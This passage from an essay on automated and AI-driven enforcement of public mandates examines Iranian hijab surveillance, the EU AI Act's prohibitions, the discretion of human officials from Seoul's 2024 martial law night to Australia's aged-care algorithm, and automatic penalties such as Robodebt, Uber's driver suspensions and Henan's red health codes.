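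It is unclear how much of this work AI does. The mission refers to "reported use" of AI to identify women on the street or in vehicles, and the parts it documents best depend on informers, number plates and text messages. The mission found that Iran's treatment of women, including the enforcement of the headscarf, amounts to gender persecution, a crime against humanity. This persecution is a greater wrong than the system's errors, and a system that never accused the wrong woman would enforce the same rule more thoroughly.

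Parliament also passed a stricter "hijab and chastity" law, but the Supreme National Security Council suspended it in December 2024. It was still unsigned by the president in March 2026, according to the UN Human Rights Council's *Report of the independent international fact-finding mission* (2026). The monitoring continued without it. An official in Isfahan province reported more than 97,500 public warnings over the New Year holiday in 2025, and that October a Tehran official announced a force of 80,000 trained volunteers.

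Yet enforcement on the street has receded. By September 2026 women in Tehran were sitting in outdoor cafes without headscarves, and top leaders were warning against a crackdown that might provoke unrest during the war with the United States, according to The Korea Times' *Iran hesitates to enforce headscarf rules amid war, economic pressures* (2026). "We can't enter into that front as we ought to because of wartime conditions," said Gholam Ali Haddad Adel, a politician and the Supreme Leader's father-in-law. The patrols have largely vanished, though the law remains and the change is uneven, as Kaviani reported in *Where Did Iran's Hijab Police Go?*

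Some of the pressure has moved to businesses. Authorities closed at least seven cafes and restaurants in Tehran on 19 July 2026 for not enforcing the hijab rule, according to a human rights group cited in Karimi and Lister's *Iranian women defy efforts by hardliners to enforce wearing of hijab*. Último Segundo's *Com mais mulheres sem véu, regime do Irã mira em boicote* (2026) reports that surveillance is spreading in workplaces and supporters of the rule are urging boycotts of businesses run by women who don't cover their hair.

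Iran's rulers could therefore identify far more women than they were willing to punish, apparently because they feared protest. An AI governor might weigh the risk of protest differently or ignore it, but this is conjecture.

### What European law forbids

Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act bans some uses of AI outright, and three of its bans concern monitoring.

- Social scoring. Nobody may use AI to rate people over time on their social behaviour or personal characteristics if the score leads to bad treatment in an unrelated context, or to treatment that is unjustified or out of proportion to the behaviour. Scoring for a specific lawful purpose, such as assessing credit risk from financial data, can remain legal.
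- Predicting individual crime. Nobody may use AI to assess the risk that a person will commit a criminal offence solely from profiling or personality traits. AI may support a human assessment that already rests on objective, verifiable facts linked to a crime.
- Live biometric identification. Police may not use AI to identify people remotely in public spaces in real time, for example by their faces. The exceptions cover searches for missing people and for victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation, imminent threats to life or of a terrorist attack, and suspects in listed serious crimes that carry a maximum sentence of at least four years.

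Even under those exceptions, a member state must first pass a law that allows live identification, and a court or independent authority must approve each use. In an emergency the police can start without approval but have to request it within 24 hours.

The bans have applied since 2 February 2025. Since August 2025, companies that break them have risked fines of up to 35 million euros or 7% of worldwide turnover, but each member state decides how far it will fine its own public authorities. The Act exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes.

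Article 5 would not prohibit many of the systems described in this section. A police force that scanned faces on the street for uncovered women would break the ban on live identification, but the ban would not cover an app like Nazer, because a number plate is not biometric data. Nor does it cover searching recorded footage afterwards, although other parts of the Act restrict this. SyRI might count as social scoring, since it used data on education and debts to single people out for fraud investigations, but its defenders could argue that looking for fraud in linked records is a specific and lawful purpose. Article 5 would probably not affect the smart meters, since they do not identify anyone by face and exceeding a water limit is not usually a crime.

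### Whether monitoring everyone would be fairer

One reply to the Dutch cases is that the problem lay in how people were chosen for checks. If officials look only in poor districts, they find only poor offenders, so the remedy would be to check everyone in the same way, for example with a meter in every home, whether an owned villa or a rented flat. The Dakar property study gives this reply some support, since the algorithm there favoured expensive homes less than officials did.

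A system that checks everyone may still flag more people than inspectors can pursue. The detector in the drought city flags 28,800 households a day, and if inspectors can visit only 1,000, somebody has to choose which ones. Automatic fines would remove that choice but would fall on 9,800 innocent households a day.

Equal monitoring can also produce unequal errors. Suppose there are a million compliant households. The detector wrongly flags 0.5% of the 800,000 in newer buildings and 3% of the 200,000 in older ones, where pipes leak. The average error rate is 1%, but the older buildings receive 6,000 of the 10,000 false accusations with only a fifth of the households. The detector also misses water that a villa draws from its own well.

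Applying an unfair rule evenly also doesn't make it fair. If cameras had caught every woman without a headscarf in Iran since 2022, the rule would have been applied more equally, but the mass defiance that made it hard to enforce might never have grown. Kolt expects AI agents' superhuman capacities for information and enforcement both to strengthen and to undermine institutions based on the rule of law, and this is one way they could do both. The SyRI judges also thought it plausible that people who don't trust the state with their data will be less willing to provide it. If they withhold it, the monitoring gets worse. A later section covers perfect enforcement, where nearly every violation is caught or made impossible.

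Random selection would keep much of the fairness with far less surveillance. If inspectors visited 1,000 of the million households each day, chosen at random, the villa and the flat would have the same chance of a visit. But a violator would have only a one in a thousand chance of getting caught on any day, so the fine would have to be 1,500 euros to deter a household that values the extra water at 1.50 euros. The city could instead keep the meters and use random visits to find out how often they are wrong. If every household were complying and the meters still flagged 10,000 a day, the inspectors would soon notice that they never found a violator.

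## Enforcement through human officials

In most cities, an official will eventually visit a household that ignores the water limit. Officials are the oldest enforcement channel, and an AI governor that controlled no machines or bank accounts would need them as much as any king did. They can also stop a mandate if they have the power to refuse and know enough to tell when they should.

### Where a case can stop

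Suppose the city flags a household for using 900 litres of water in a day, three times its limit. An inspector may issue a notice, give a warning, postpone the visit until next week, or close the case after finding a burst pipe. If the household won't open the door, a police officer decides whether excess water use justifies forcing entry. A prosecutor can drop the case, and a judge can reduce the fine or, in many countries, rule that the limit itself is unlawful. The political scientist Michael Lipsky argued in 1980 that teachers, police officers and welfare workers in effect make public policy, because a rule reaches people only as these officials apply it.

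Small amounts of leniency add up. If four officials in turn each pursue 80% of the cases that reach them, only about 410 of every 1,000 cases end in a penalty (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.41), even though no official has defied the AI. The 590 or so households that escape a penalty will include those with burst pipes, and perhaps a relative of an inspector.

An AI governor could track these losses, ask for explanations and recommend replacing the most lenient inspectors. It would have more trouble if all the inspectors covering a district thought 300 litres was too little and stopped issuing notices, because the limit would have no force there until the city found other inspectors.

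### Rulers and the people who carry out their orders

The idea that rulers depend on cooperation is older than modern bureaucracy. In the sixteenth century the French writer Étienne de La Boétie argued, in the *Discourse on Voluntary Servitude*, that a tyrant has only two eyes and two hands, and that the tyrant's subjects supply the rest. In his account, five or six people have the tyrant's ear, six hundred profit under them, and six thousand more profit under the six hundred. David Hume wrote in 1741 that governors have "nothing to support them but opinion". Hume added that an emperor might drive ordinary subjects like animals, but had to persuade the palace guard to follow.

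The sociologist Max Weber argued that any ruler of a large population needs an administrative staff, who obey out of habit, material interest and belief in the ruler's legitimacy. He thought a ruler may not need the population to believe in its legitimacy if the staff's interests lie with the ruler and the population is helpless. The attitudes of a few thousand officials could therefore matter more to an AI governor than those of a million households.

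In 1973, Gene Sharp, an American theorist of nonviolent resistance, argued that every source of a ruler's power, including the ability to punish, depends on obedience, so people can weaken a ruler by refusing to obey. Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan later compiled data on 323 campaigns between 1900 and 2006 that sought to overthrow a government, end an occupation or secede. About 53% of the mainly nonviolent campaigns succeeded, against 26% of the violent ones. Campaigns were far more likely to succeed when members of the security forces defected. Large nonviolent campaigns were more likely to cause defections, partly because large crowds include people the police know. Chenoweth tells of a Serbian officer who ignored an order to fire on protesters in 2000 because the officer's children might have been among them.

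The correlation overstates the effect of defection, since soldiers also change sides when they expect the government to lose. More recent campaigns have also done worse. Chenoweth reported in 2020 that fewer than 34% of nonviolent revolutions since 2010 had succeeded, compared with 8% of violent ones. A single refusal may also achieve little. In 1989 Major General Xu Qinxian refused to lead the 38th Group Army against the protesters in Beijing. The army replaced him, the crackdown went ahead, and a court later sentenced him to five years in prison. In Bahrain in 2011, the security forces, which the government had recruited partly abroad, stayed loyal.

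### South Korea, December 2024

Refusals mattered more in Seoul. On the night of 3 December 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law and sent soldiers to the National Assembly, which can end martial law by a majority of all 300 members. Several people in the chain of command later testified that they had held back:

- Colonel Kim Moon-sang, an operations officer at the command that controls the airspace over central Seoul, withheld clearance for the special forces' helicopters, which delayed them by about 40 minutes.
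- Lieutenant General Kwak Jong-keun, the head of special forces, sent troops to the building but did not carry out an order to break down the doors and drag lawmakers out.
- Colonel Cho Sung-hyun, who also received an order to remove lawmakers, told reinforcements not to cross the bridge to the Assembly.
- Hong Jang-won, a deputy director of the intelligence service, heard a list of politicians whom the military wanted help in finding, and gave no help.

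Yoon denied ordering anyone to remove lawmakers. About two and a half hours after the declaration, all 190 members present voted to end martial law. They needed 151 votes, so soldiers could have blocked the motion by removing 40 of them. When the Constitutional Court removed Yoon from office in April 2025, it attributed the Assembly's quick vote to citizens' resistance and to soldiers and police carrying out their duties half-heartedly. According to *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI*, from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, the commanders' refusals probably prevented something worse.

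The refusals were partial, though. Police closed the Assembly's gates, and some lawmakers had to climb the fence. Troops entered the building, where staff slowed them with furniture and fire extinguishers. Kwak had obeyed the order to deploy before refusing the next one. The officers' refusals still gave the lawmakers time, which they used. Forethought worries that if AI systems replace officials and soldiers, nobody will be left to refuse or stall an unlawful order. A later section covers machines that use force.

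### Automation bias and targets

The officers in Seoul could see what their orders meant, but an official who receives a recommendation from software often can't tell whether it is wrong, and may not check. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it properly. In a flight simulation that Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published in 1999, people without a computer aid caught 97% of the events they had to respond to, while people with a usually reliable aid caught only 59% of the events it failed to announce.

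Expertise helps people resist wrong suggestions from an AI, but not enough. In a 2023 German study, Thomas Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists grade mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. The most experienced were right about 82% of the time when the suggestion was correct and 45% when it was wrong. For the least experienced, the figures were 80% and 20%.

Officials do not always trust software more than they trust people. Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc ran three experiments in the Netherlands, the last with 1,345 civil servants, and found that participants followed an algorithm's prediction no more readily than a human expert's. In one experiment, participants were more likely to follow advice that matched ethnic stereotypes, whether it came from the algorithm or the expert. The civil servants did not show this pattern. The researchers suggest that the childcare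 benefits scandal had recently made them more alert to discrimination.

Working conditions may matter as much as psychology. An inspector who must close 40 cases in an eight-hour day has 12 minutes for each. If accepting the AI's proposed fine takes one click and changing it requires a page of written reasons, nearly all the fines will go through, even though the inspector is free to change any of them. In Poland, software sorted unemployed people into three groups that determined what help they got. Job-centre staff could change the result, but did so in fewer than one case in a hundred. The software may have been right nearly every time, but we can't tell that from how rarely staff changed its results.

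### The Integrated Assessment Tool

Australia has gone further and told officials to accept the result. Its Integrated Assessment Tool determines how much publicly funded help an older person gets at home. *Aged care single assessment system*, a page from the national audit office (ANAO), describes the tool as a rules-based algorithm, and the minister for aged care, Sam Rae, says it uses no artificial intelligence. The case is still relevant to an AI governor, because whether an official can overrule a program does not depend on how the program works.

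An assessor interviews the person and enters the answers, using up to 11 standard clinical tests. An algorithm then considers what the person can do, how well existing help meets their needs, and "compounding factors" that make some cases more complicated. It assigns one of eight funding levels, a place in a more basic support programme, or no ongoing help. A second algorithm sets the person's priority, and an official called an assessment delegate signs the decision. Hindustan Times' *Australia's aged care algorithm is under fire. At last, someone's listening* reports that the levels run from 10,731 to 78,106 Australian dollars a year, and that being placed one level too low can cost a person between 5,300 and 20,000 dollars.

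The restriction took effect on 1 November 2025. In talking points released under freedom of information law (*FOI 26-2690 documents related to the Integrated Assessment Tool*, 2026), the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing told assessment organisations that assessors had to accept the tool's outcome whenever they recommended ongoing home support. The legal rules set the criteria for each level and, on the department's reading, left no room for a different one, so a delegate signs each decision but cannot choose another level. The software kept an override button for other purposes, such as end-of-life care. The department planned to monitor its use and to raise any departures from the guidance when managing its contracts with the organisations, though it promised to be "supportive and educational" at first.

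The government's main argument is fairness. Minister Rae said in the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Radio interview with Minister Rae, ABC Melbourne Drive* (2026) that the rules have to be the same for everyone. AAP's *Minister backs aged-care automation likened to robodebt* reported that the old system had wrongly allocated more than 4 billion dollars. Cost probably mattered too, since The Nightly's *Health officials reveal no audit on algorithm which assesses older Aussies* reported that the government removed the override as part of its 2024–25 budget. The Inspector-General of Aged Care, who monitors the aged-care system, told the Senate in the submission *Inquiry into the Support at Home Program* (2026) that the tool and other features of the programme also work to ration access and limit spending.

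Nobody has shown how often the tool is wrong. The department tested the tool's questions on 22,002 people in 2023 and hired the consultancy Taylor Fry to review the data. Taylor Fry gave its opinion on a system that would run alongside human funding decisions. The review did not cover whether the system could work without a human decision-maker, and the reviewers thought it prudent to run such systems for a period before they determined anyone's funding. According to The Nightly, no outside professional checked the actual results before the launch.

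HelloCare's *Coalition vows to give aged care assessors the power to overrule* (2026) reports that the department received 989 requests for internal review between November 2025 and June 2026, up from 170 in the whole of 2024–25. The Medical Republic's *What are human assessors good for* reports that earlier, when the total was about 800, officials told a Senate committee they had finished 181 reviews and changed 24 decisions, or about 13%. This might mean that the tool is usually right. It might also mean that reviewers can correct a wrong answer on the form but can't change a level they think is too low, because the rules presumably bind them too.

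On 2 July 2026 the Senate passed a bill to restore the override, with only the governing Labor Party against it. Brown explains in *Labor backs down on irreversible age care algorithm* that Labor has the votes to block the bill in the House of Representatives. Rae instead offered to let delegates refer difficult cases to the head of the department, who could then decide differently. Rae also said the bill would cost 6 to 11 billion dollars and lengthen waits to about five months. Egan (2026) calls these figures unsubstantiated in *Backtracking Minister promises to act on human oversight of home care algorithm*.

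The Commonwealth Ombudsman, Iain Anderson, reported on 26 October 2026 that the department had administered the system unreasonably and that the law gave assessors no authority to replace the system's decisions. Anderson did not test whether the results were clinically correct, but he recommended a law allowing delegates to replace decisions that were clinically inappropriate or against the person's interests. The department only noted the recommendation, and it expects its narrower route for exceptional cases to begin in January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026). Orange City Life's *Watchdog urges human touch to veto aged care decisions* quotes Anderson as writing that the department "did not, and may still not, understand" key parts of the legal framework it had created. A Senate committee has since called for an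 immediate change in the law, according to HeadTopics' *Senate Report Calls for Human Override of Support at Home Algorithms*.

The department has blamed assessors for wrong results on the grounds that the tool works from what they enter, according to The Medical Republic's *DoHDA blames humans if algorithm gets SAH assessment wrong*. An assessor who thinks a result is too low might be tempted to score the next client's answers as slightly more severe. This hidden discretion would be harder to check than an override with a written reason.

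### Software that leaves out the choice

Officials can also lose their discretion even when the law gives it to them. In 2022 the Australian parliament required officials to consider a job seeker's circumstances before cancelling income support for a missed obligation. Nobody added this step to the software, which kept cancelling payments automatically. According to IDM's *Automated Decisions Breached Law for Thousands*, 9,642 people lost payments unlawfully between April 2022 and July 2024.

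The officials did not make up for the missing step themselves. iTnews' *Job seekers had payments cancelled unlawfully by gov IT system* reported the Ombudsman's finding that once officials had decided that someone had no reasonable excuse, they did not consider whether to cancel at all. Outside lawyers noticed the error in September 2023 while advising on something else, and the department took almost ten more months to pause the cancellations. It seems that people can overlook a choice the law gives them when their software does not offer it.

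British law gives people specific safeguards against decisions that software makes alone, but these do not apply if an official is meaningfully involved. Huq (2026), in *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs*, argues that the official's existing duty to make reasonable inquiries should protect people in those cases. In a 1976 case the House of Lords held that a minister must take reasonable steps to get the information a decision needs. Huq would extend this duty to checking whether an AI system is suitable and reliable, and would require more inquiry the more the official relies on it. A water inspector could hardly do this alone, so the duty would fall on the city, which would have to know the detector's error rate before sending an inspector to anyone's door.

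### Whether officials should be able to refuse

Michael Livermore, a law professor at the University of Virginia, argues in The Regulatory Review's *The Political Limits of Algorithmic Governance* that liberal democracy depends on friction. Officials argue with one another, object to orders and delay the ones they oppose, which protects people from hasty or tyrannical uses of power even when an elected government gives the orders. Livermore uses "algocracy" for government in which algorithms support human institutions, and "algoarchy" for government in which people no longer have places to resist. A better algorithm does not preserve this resistance, since it only strengthens the case for removing people. Isolated workers clicking "approve" do not preserve it either, because they have no one to argue with and no way to push back together.

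Livermore accepts that algorithms bring consistency and that Albania, where procurement is corrupt, may be a place to rely on them. But Livermore notes that even there, an official who steers contracts to a newly organised community may be bringing it into politics, and that software designed to stop favouritism could stop this too. To a losing bidder, this might look much the same as favouritism.

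The counterargument is that friction protects whoever the officials favour. After the US Supreme Court ruled against school segregation in 1954, officials across the South delayed integration for years. In Dakar, as an earlier section described, human valuers undertaxed the most expensive homes. Jon Kleinberg and colleagues estimated from New York City data that an algorithm could have jailed about 42% fewer defendants before trial than the city's judges did, with no increase in crime. Overrides can also be biased. Alex Albright found that Kentucky judges, who could override the recommendation attached to a risk score, did so more harshly for Black defendants than for similar white ones.

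Albright could find this only because the state had recorded both the recommendations and the judges' decisions. This suggests a middle course of letting officials override decisions, requiring a reason, and having someone else look for patterns in the overrides. The Australian software already asks for a reason when an assessor uses the override button. The city could do the same, and would soon notice if most of one inspector's exemptions went to one street. This would not fully satisfy Livermore, because an authority that reviews every override can also punish the ones it dislikes, and South Korea's officers would have had to enter their reasons in a system that the president's allies controlled. The risk seems worth taking for water fines, but not for orders to use force against a parliament.

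### The four questions for officials

An official has real discretion, rather than just a title or a signature, if they can change the outcome and know enough to see when they should. The officers in Seoul had real discretion to refuse, though at some risk to themselves. Australia's assessors have almost no discretion over the funding level. Rae's planned route would create some, but only for one official at the top of the department, who would see only the cases that delegates send up.

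Withdrawing an AI is easier when officials enforce its decisions than with most other channels, as long as the officials keep practising the work themselves. If Australia switched off its algorithm, assessors would still know how to interview an 85-year-old and judge what help that person needs. Assessments could be slow, since about 113,150 people were already waiting for one in October 2025, before the tool became binding. Skill could become a problem too, because assessors who joined after November 2025 have never chosen a funding level.

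People can contest a decision most effectively when an official is at the door. The family of eight can show the inspector that eight people live there, and an inspector with real discretion can raise the limit on the spot. Without that discretion, the family has to write to an office. In Australia, an older person has 28 days to ask for a review, often without knowing how the answers led to the result. The department published details of the algorithm only in October 2026, and the Ombudsman was not sure that outside experts could use them to reproduce a decision.

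Officials with only nominal discretion can still help people form an independent belief about the authority, because the officials see what happens. Ageing Australia, an association of care providers, has collected more than 150 cases that it says the tool got wrong, according to Aged Care Insite's *Senate votes to reinstate human oversight of aged care assessment tool*. Lynda Henderson, who helped design the tool, has spoken publicly of "fury" at its use as a prescriptive algorithm. None of these people could change a funding level, but without them the Senate would have had little to go on besides the department's own account.

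## Enforcement through money, accounts and public services

A city that can change a household's records can enforce a mandate without sending an inspector to ask for the household's cooperation. It can take a fine out of a bank account, stop a benefit, suspend an account or block a permit, and each takes effect as soon as the record changes. The household then has to persuade the city to reverse the change.

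### A fine that collects itself

Suppose the drought city sends its fines by post. The family of eight, which the register lists as a couple, gets a bill for 42 euros and puts it in a drawer. To collect the money, the city has to send a reminder, then take the family to court and show that the limit was right, and finally send a bailiff. The family keeps its money in the meantime. Several people look at the case along the way, and the process costs far more than 42 euros, so the city has good reason to drop weak cases.

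Suppose the law lets the AI debit the account. The meter sends a reading of 900 litres at midnight, the software compares this with the couple's limit and instructs the bank, and the 42 euros are gone by breakfast. The family pays unless it acts, and to get the money back it has to notice the debit, find out what it was for, prove that eight people live there and wait for an answer. The AI takes another 42 euros every day until the register is corrected. If the city needs four weeks to reply, the family will have lost 1,176 euros, and its rent payment may have bounced.

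The family could have the same right of appeal in both versions, but delay costs the city money in the first and the family money in the second.

Many people would not appeal. If an appeal takes three hours, recovering a 42-euro fine earns 14 euros an hour, and only for those who win. The detector described earlier wrongly flags 9,800 households a day, so the city would take 411,600 euros a day from innocent people. If one in ten of them got the money back, the city would keep about 370,000 euros a day. It would have a financial reason to make the appeal form hard to find.

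Automatic collection still has considerable advantages. It is cheap, and the owner of the swimming pool can't avoid paying by hiring a lawyer and outlasting the city. Many countries collect income tax this way, with employers deducting it before they pay workers. Most people put up with this, probably in part because a yearly return corrects mistakes and refunds any excess. The city would need a similar way to correct its fines, but more often than once a year.

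### How Robodebt produced false debts

From July 2015 to November 2019, Australia ran an automatic collection scheme, which became known as Robodebt, on people who had received social security payments. The software did simple arithmetic and was not AI in today's sense, but it did what an AI governor's collection system would do. It identified a supposed violation, calculated a sum and started to recover it, usually without anyone investigating the case.

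Australian benefits depend on what a person earns each fortnight, and recipients reported those earnings to Centrelink, the agency that pays benefits. The tax office had only a total for a longer period, often the whole year. According to the summary in the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2) [2021] FCA 634* (2021), the system divided that total evenly across the fortnights and compared the average with what the person had reported. If the average was higher, it treated the difference as undeclared income.

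Suppose someone earns 1,200 Australian dollars a fortnight from July to December, then leaves work to study and claims a student benefit from January to June. The person correctly reports no earnings in those 13 fortnights. Tax office records show 15,600 dollars for the year, which the system averages to 600 dollars in each of the 26 fortnights. It therefore counts 7,800 dollars of undeclared income in the second half of the year. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned (the actual rules are more complicated), the system demands 3,900 dollars, although the person owes nothing.

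This is close to what happened to Deanna Amato, whose test case ended the scheme. Amato had worked full-time for the first half of the financial year and claimed a student payment only afterwards. The social policy researcher Peter Whiteford describes her case, and cites figures from an expert report for the later public inquiry, in The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense*. Among recipients who had any income, fewer than 3% of those on youth payments had a stable income over the year, compared with around 5% of those on unemployment and student payments and between 5% and 10% of those on parenting payments. More than 90% of those with variable incomes at times earned over 100 dollars a fortnight more or less than their average.

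Spreading a year's income evenly across the months gave wrong results for nearly everyone with earnings. The errors usually favoured the government, because people claim benefits in the months when they earn little, and averaging adds income they earned in other months.

### Who had to prove what

Centrelink had compared its records with tax data for years. The older system found about 300,000 discrepancies a year, and staff investigated roughly 20,000 of the most serious. The government expected the automated version to send 20,000 notices a week, which was possible because recipients had to do the investigating instead of staff.

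Beach (2026), in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement) [2026] FCA 1029*, the judgment approving the latest compensation, describes how this worked. When the system found a possible overpayment, the government decided that the person owed the money unless they supplied information that explained the discrepancy. A recipient might need payslips from a café job several years earlier, and some alleged debts were older than the period for which the tax office tells people to keep records.

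The law required Centrelink to be satisfied that a person had been overpaid in a particular fortnight, and an annual income total can't establish that, as a lawyer explained in LSJ, a magazine for the legal profession. Officials had previously averaged income only rarely, and usually with the recipient's agreement. In 2017 a Senate committee saw a conflict of interest, because the department recovered more money when people found it harder to prove their real income.

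To collect, the government reduced people's later benefits, took their tax refunds and money from their bank accounts, and used private debt collectors. The New Daily's *Robodebt victims urge action on royal commission report* (2023) reports that a collection agency took 11,500 dollars from Felicity de Somerville's bank account in 2017.

The government unlawfully claimed at least 1.763 billion dollars from about 433,000 people and recovered about 751 million from 381,000 of them. So 88% of the people with an unlawful debt lost money, nearly 2,000 dollars each on average. Presumably some paid because they believed the letter, and others because they could not find their payslips or wanted the collectors to stop.

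### What the courts did, and how long it took

Some people appealed and won. By the end of May 2017, a tribunal had rejected income averaging in about 29 decisions, according to the Federal Court of Australia. The government did not change the scheme to fit those decisions or appeal against them, although an appeal would have let a court settle the question for everyone. So the system kept making the same error for people who had not appealed. The scheme ended only after Amato went to the Federal Court, where the government conceded in November 2019 that the debt was invalid.

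A class action followed, and in June 2021 Justice Bernard Murphy approved a 112 million dollar settlement, on top of the government's promise to cancel the debts and refund what it had taken. Murphy called the scheme "a massive failure of public administration" but found little evidence that ministers or senior officials had known it was unlawful.

That evidence came from the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry that reported in July 2023. Government lawyers had warned in late 2014 that averaging might not be consistent with the law. The proposal that went to Cabinet in 2015 did not mention averaging and falsely stated that the way income was assessed would not change. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese's statement on the day of the report, *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, quoted the report's conclusion that Robodebt was "neither fair nor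 legal" and that it traumatised people "on the off-chance they might owe money".

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) made 57 recommendations, two of which deal directly with automatic collection. The first is that where the government automates decisions, it should give people a clear way to seek review, explain the process in plain language and open the rules and algorithms to independent experts. The second is that officials should not start or continue recovering a debt while someone disputes it, unless a law expressly says otherwise. This would shift most of the cost of delay back to the state.

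After the new evidence emerged, two group members challenged the 2021 settlement, and on 23 June 2026 Justice Beach approved a further 475 million dollars in compensation, plus legal and administrative costs. The judge called Robodebt "a fiasco in public administration" and wrote that there were many documented cases of deaths connected to a demand. People close to someone who died can now claim if they developed a psychiatric illness as a result. The government again settled without admitting liability.

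People from whom the government recovered money on an unlawful debt can usually take 1,750 dollars without proving any loss. People who never paid can get 1,000 dollars if they show that the demand harmed them. Anyone with a larger loss can ask for an individual assessment, which allows up to 50,000 dollars for psychiatric injury. The administrators expected to make the fixed payments between October 2026 and March 2027 and to start the individual payments in mid-2028, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*, updated in October 2026. The Independent's *Australia agrees record payout for victims of illegal Robodebt scheme* put the total redress at about 2.4 billion dollars, most of it cancelled or refunded debts.

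Even this remedy required victims to register. The Federal Court of Australia's *Notice of Proposed Settlement* (2025) told people that they would lose any claim to compensation unless they registered by 6 March 2026, a deadline the court later extended to mid-May. The government had used its own records to find 433,000 people to pursue, and again to send the notices, but it did not automatically pay everyone on the list.

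Disputes like Robodebt have also happened in other countries. *Beyond Explanation* (2026) covers 30 disputes over automated decisions on government benefits, including the Dutch childcare scandal and a Michigan case that led to a $20 million settlement. Between 2013 and 2015, Michigan used software called MiDAS to accuse unemployed people of fraud. When the state checked 22,427 cases that the software had decided alone, it found no fraud in 93% of them.

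### Who can stop an automatic fine

When a fine is collected through linked databases, few people are in a position to refuse to enforce it. Centrelink's staff could object, and the Royal Commission recommended better ways for them to do so, but the system could raise a debt without their agreement. A bank that receives a valid instruction to debit an account has little reason to ask whether the family has six children.

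Switching the system off is much easier than undoing the deductions it has already made. When the Australian government gave up averaging, it went back to asking for evidence such as payslips, and benefits continued, but the last compensation payments will come almost nine years after the scheme ended. A city could limit this problem by holding disputed fines in a separate account until someone has checked them.

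In theory, people can contest fines fairly well, because fines can be refunded with interest. This works only if the fines are small and appeals are decided quickly. Even 29 tribunal victories were not enough to correct the system. The drought city would need a rule to stop issuing a type of fine altogether after a set number of successful appeals on the same ground.

The family can form an independent belief about the decision because it knows how many people live in its house. Amato could see from the dates that the calculation was wrong, but only after finding out how the government had done it. Many of the original notices did not explain the calculation, and a household cannot check a debit without an explanation.

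### Uber's suspended drivers

A fine takes a fixed sum, but suspending an account can take away a person's means of earning money, and a private company can do it without a law authorizing it. On 21 August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority announced a fine of 824,990,000 euros against Uber for letting software suspend its drivers. CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026), an account by the French data protection regulator, traces the case to a 2020 complaint by a human rights group, the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, on behalf of more than 170 drivers (171, according to the National Law Review). The Dutch authority handled the complaint because Uber's European headquarters are in Amsterdam.

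The case covers 2018 to 2022. Uber's systems tracked customer ratings and checked for signs of fraud, such as drivers taking detours to raise the fare or accepting trips they did not intend to complete. Suspected fraud or a low rating led to temporary suspension, and the Dutch authority found that drivers with persistently low ratings sometimes lost their accounts permanently.

The authority treated these suspensions as solely automated decisions, meaning decisions with a legal or similarly serious effect on a person, made without meaningful human involvement. European data protection law restricts such decisions (a later section covers individuals' rights under it). Losing the income from the platform was serious enough to count. "From one moment to the next they no longer had any income," the authority's deputy chair, Monique Verdier, said in Reuters' *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber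 $966 million for automating driver suspensions*. The authority also found that Uber had not properly told drivers about the automated decisions.

Uber disputes much of this. It says that fraud suspensions were usually brief, that it never automated a permanent deactivation, and that drivers could challenge suspensions. It also points out that only 126 drivers in Europe lost their accounts over low ratings in 2021. But the fine also covers suspensions for suspected fraud, and the authority based it on Uber's worldwide turnover, setting it at almost 2%. Uber has appealed, according to the law firm Mills & Reeve's commentary *€825m Fine For Uber Shines Spotlight On Automated Decision Making* (2026), so a court may still reduce or overturn the fine.

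PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026) reports that the conduct has stopped, according to the Dutch authority. The drivers receive nothing from the fine. A Swiss digital-rights group that helped them is preparing a class action for compensation, more than six years after the complaint. A driver who is blocked from working needs an answer within about a day, and by that measure the largest penalty in the case did very little for the drivers.

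### Russia's draft register and the Henan health codes

States can block much more than a single source of income. In April 2023 Russia passed a law creating an electronic register of people liable for military service and another of the summonses sent to them. A summons counts as delivered seven days after it appears in the register, whether or not the person has opened it. From then on the person may not leave the country. Someone who has not reported within 20 days of the date on the summons also loses the right to drive, to take out a loan, to register a car or a home, and to register as self-employed.

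An officer does not have to find the person to impose any of these restrictions. The paper system's weak point was that people could avoid a summons by not answering the door. The quickest way to lift the restrictions is to report to the enlistment office, which is what the person had refused to do. The authorities must then remove the restrictions within a day. Russian officials first promised the electronic system for late 2024, but by autumn 2025 they were using electronic summonses in only a few regions, including Moscow.

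In 2022, Chinese officials used the country's pandemic health code system against bank customers. People had to show a health code on their phones to enter buildings or board trains, and a red code meant quarantine. That spring, several small rural banks in Henan province froze their customers' deposits. When depositors travelled to the provincial capital, Zhengzhou, in June to demand their money, their codes turned red.

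City investigators later confirmed that officials had given red codes to 1,317 depositors. Only 446 of them had scanned a code on arriving in Zhengzhou. The other 871 had not been in the city and had scanned a Zhengzhou code that someone sent them. The city punished five officials, including a senior member of its pandemic command. The red codes allowed ticket gates to block depositors as a public health measure, so no police officer had to stop them at the station and explain why.

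### Who can restore a blocked service

The people who ordered and entered the red codes in Zhengzhou could have refused. But only a handful of officials had to cooperate, whereas keeping more than a thousand people out of a city by force would have required many police. With Russia's register and Uber's system, not even a handful of people has to cooperate once the software applies the rules by itself. A clerk at a vehicle office who sees a block on the screen usually can't remove it and may not know the reason for it.

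Withdrawing the system is also harder than with fines, because the offices that provide services come to rely on the register. If Russia switched its register off, a vehicle office would have to decide whether to register everybody's cars or nobody's. The designers settle this in advance, often without discussing it, when they decide what an office should do if the database doesn't answer. The service can run without the system for a while if no answer is treated as "allowed", but if it is treated as "blocked", the authority can't suspend the AI without stopping the service.

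Contesting a cut-off afterwards does little good, because a successful appeal can't undo a missed funeral abroad or a month without work. This is an argument for hearing people before cutting them off, except in urgent cases. Uber could reasonably block a driver immediately over an alleged assault, but it has time to call a driver before blocking them over a low star rating.

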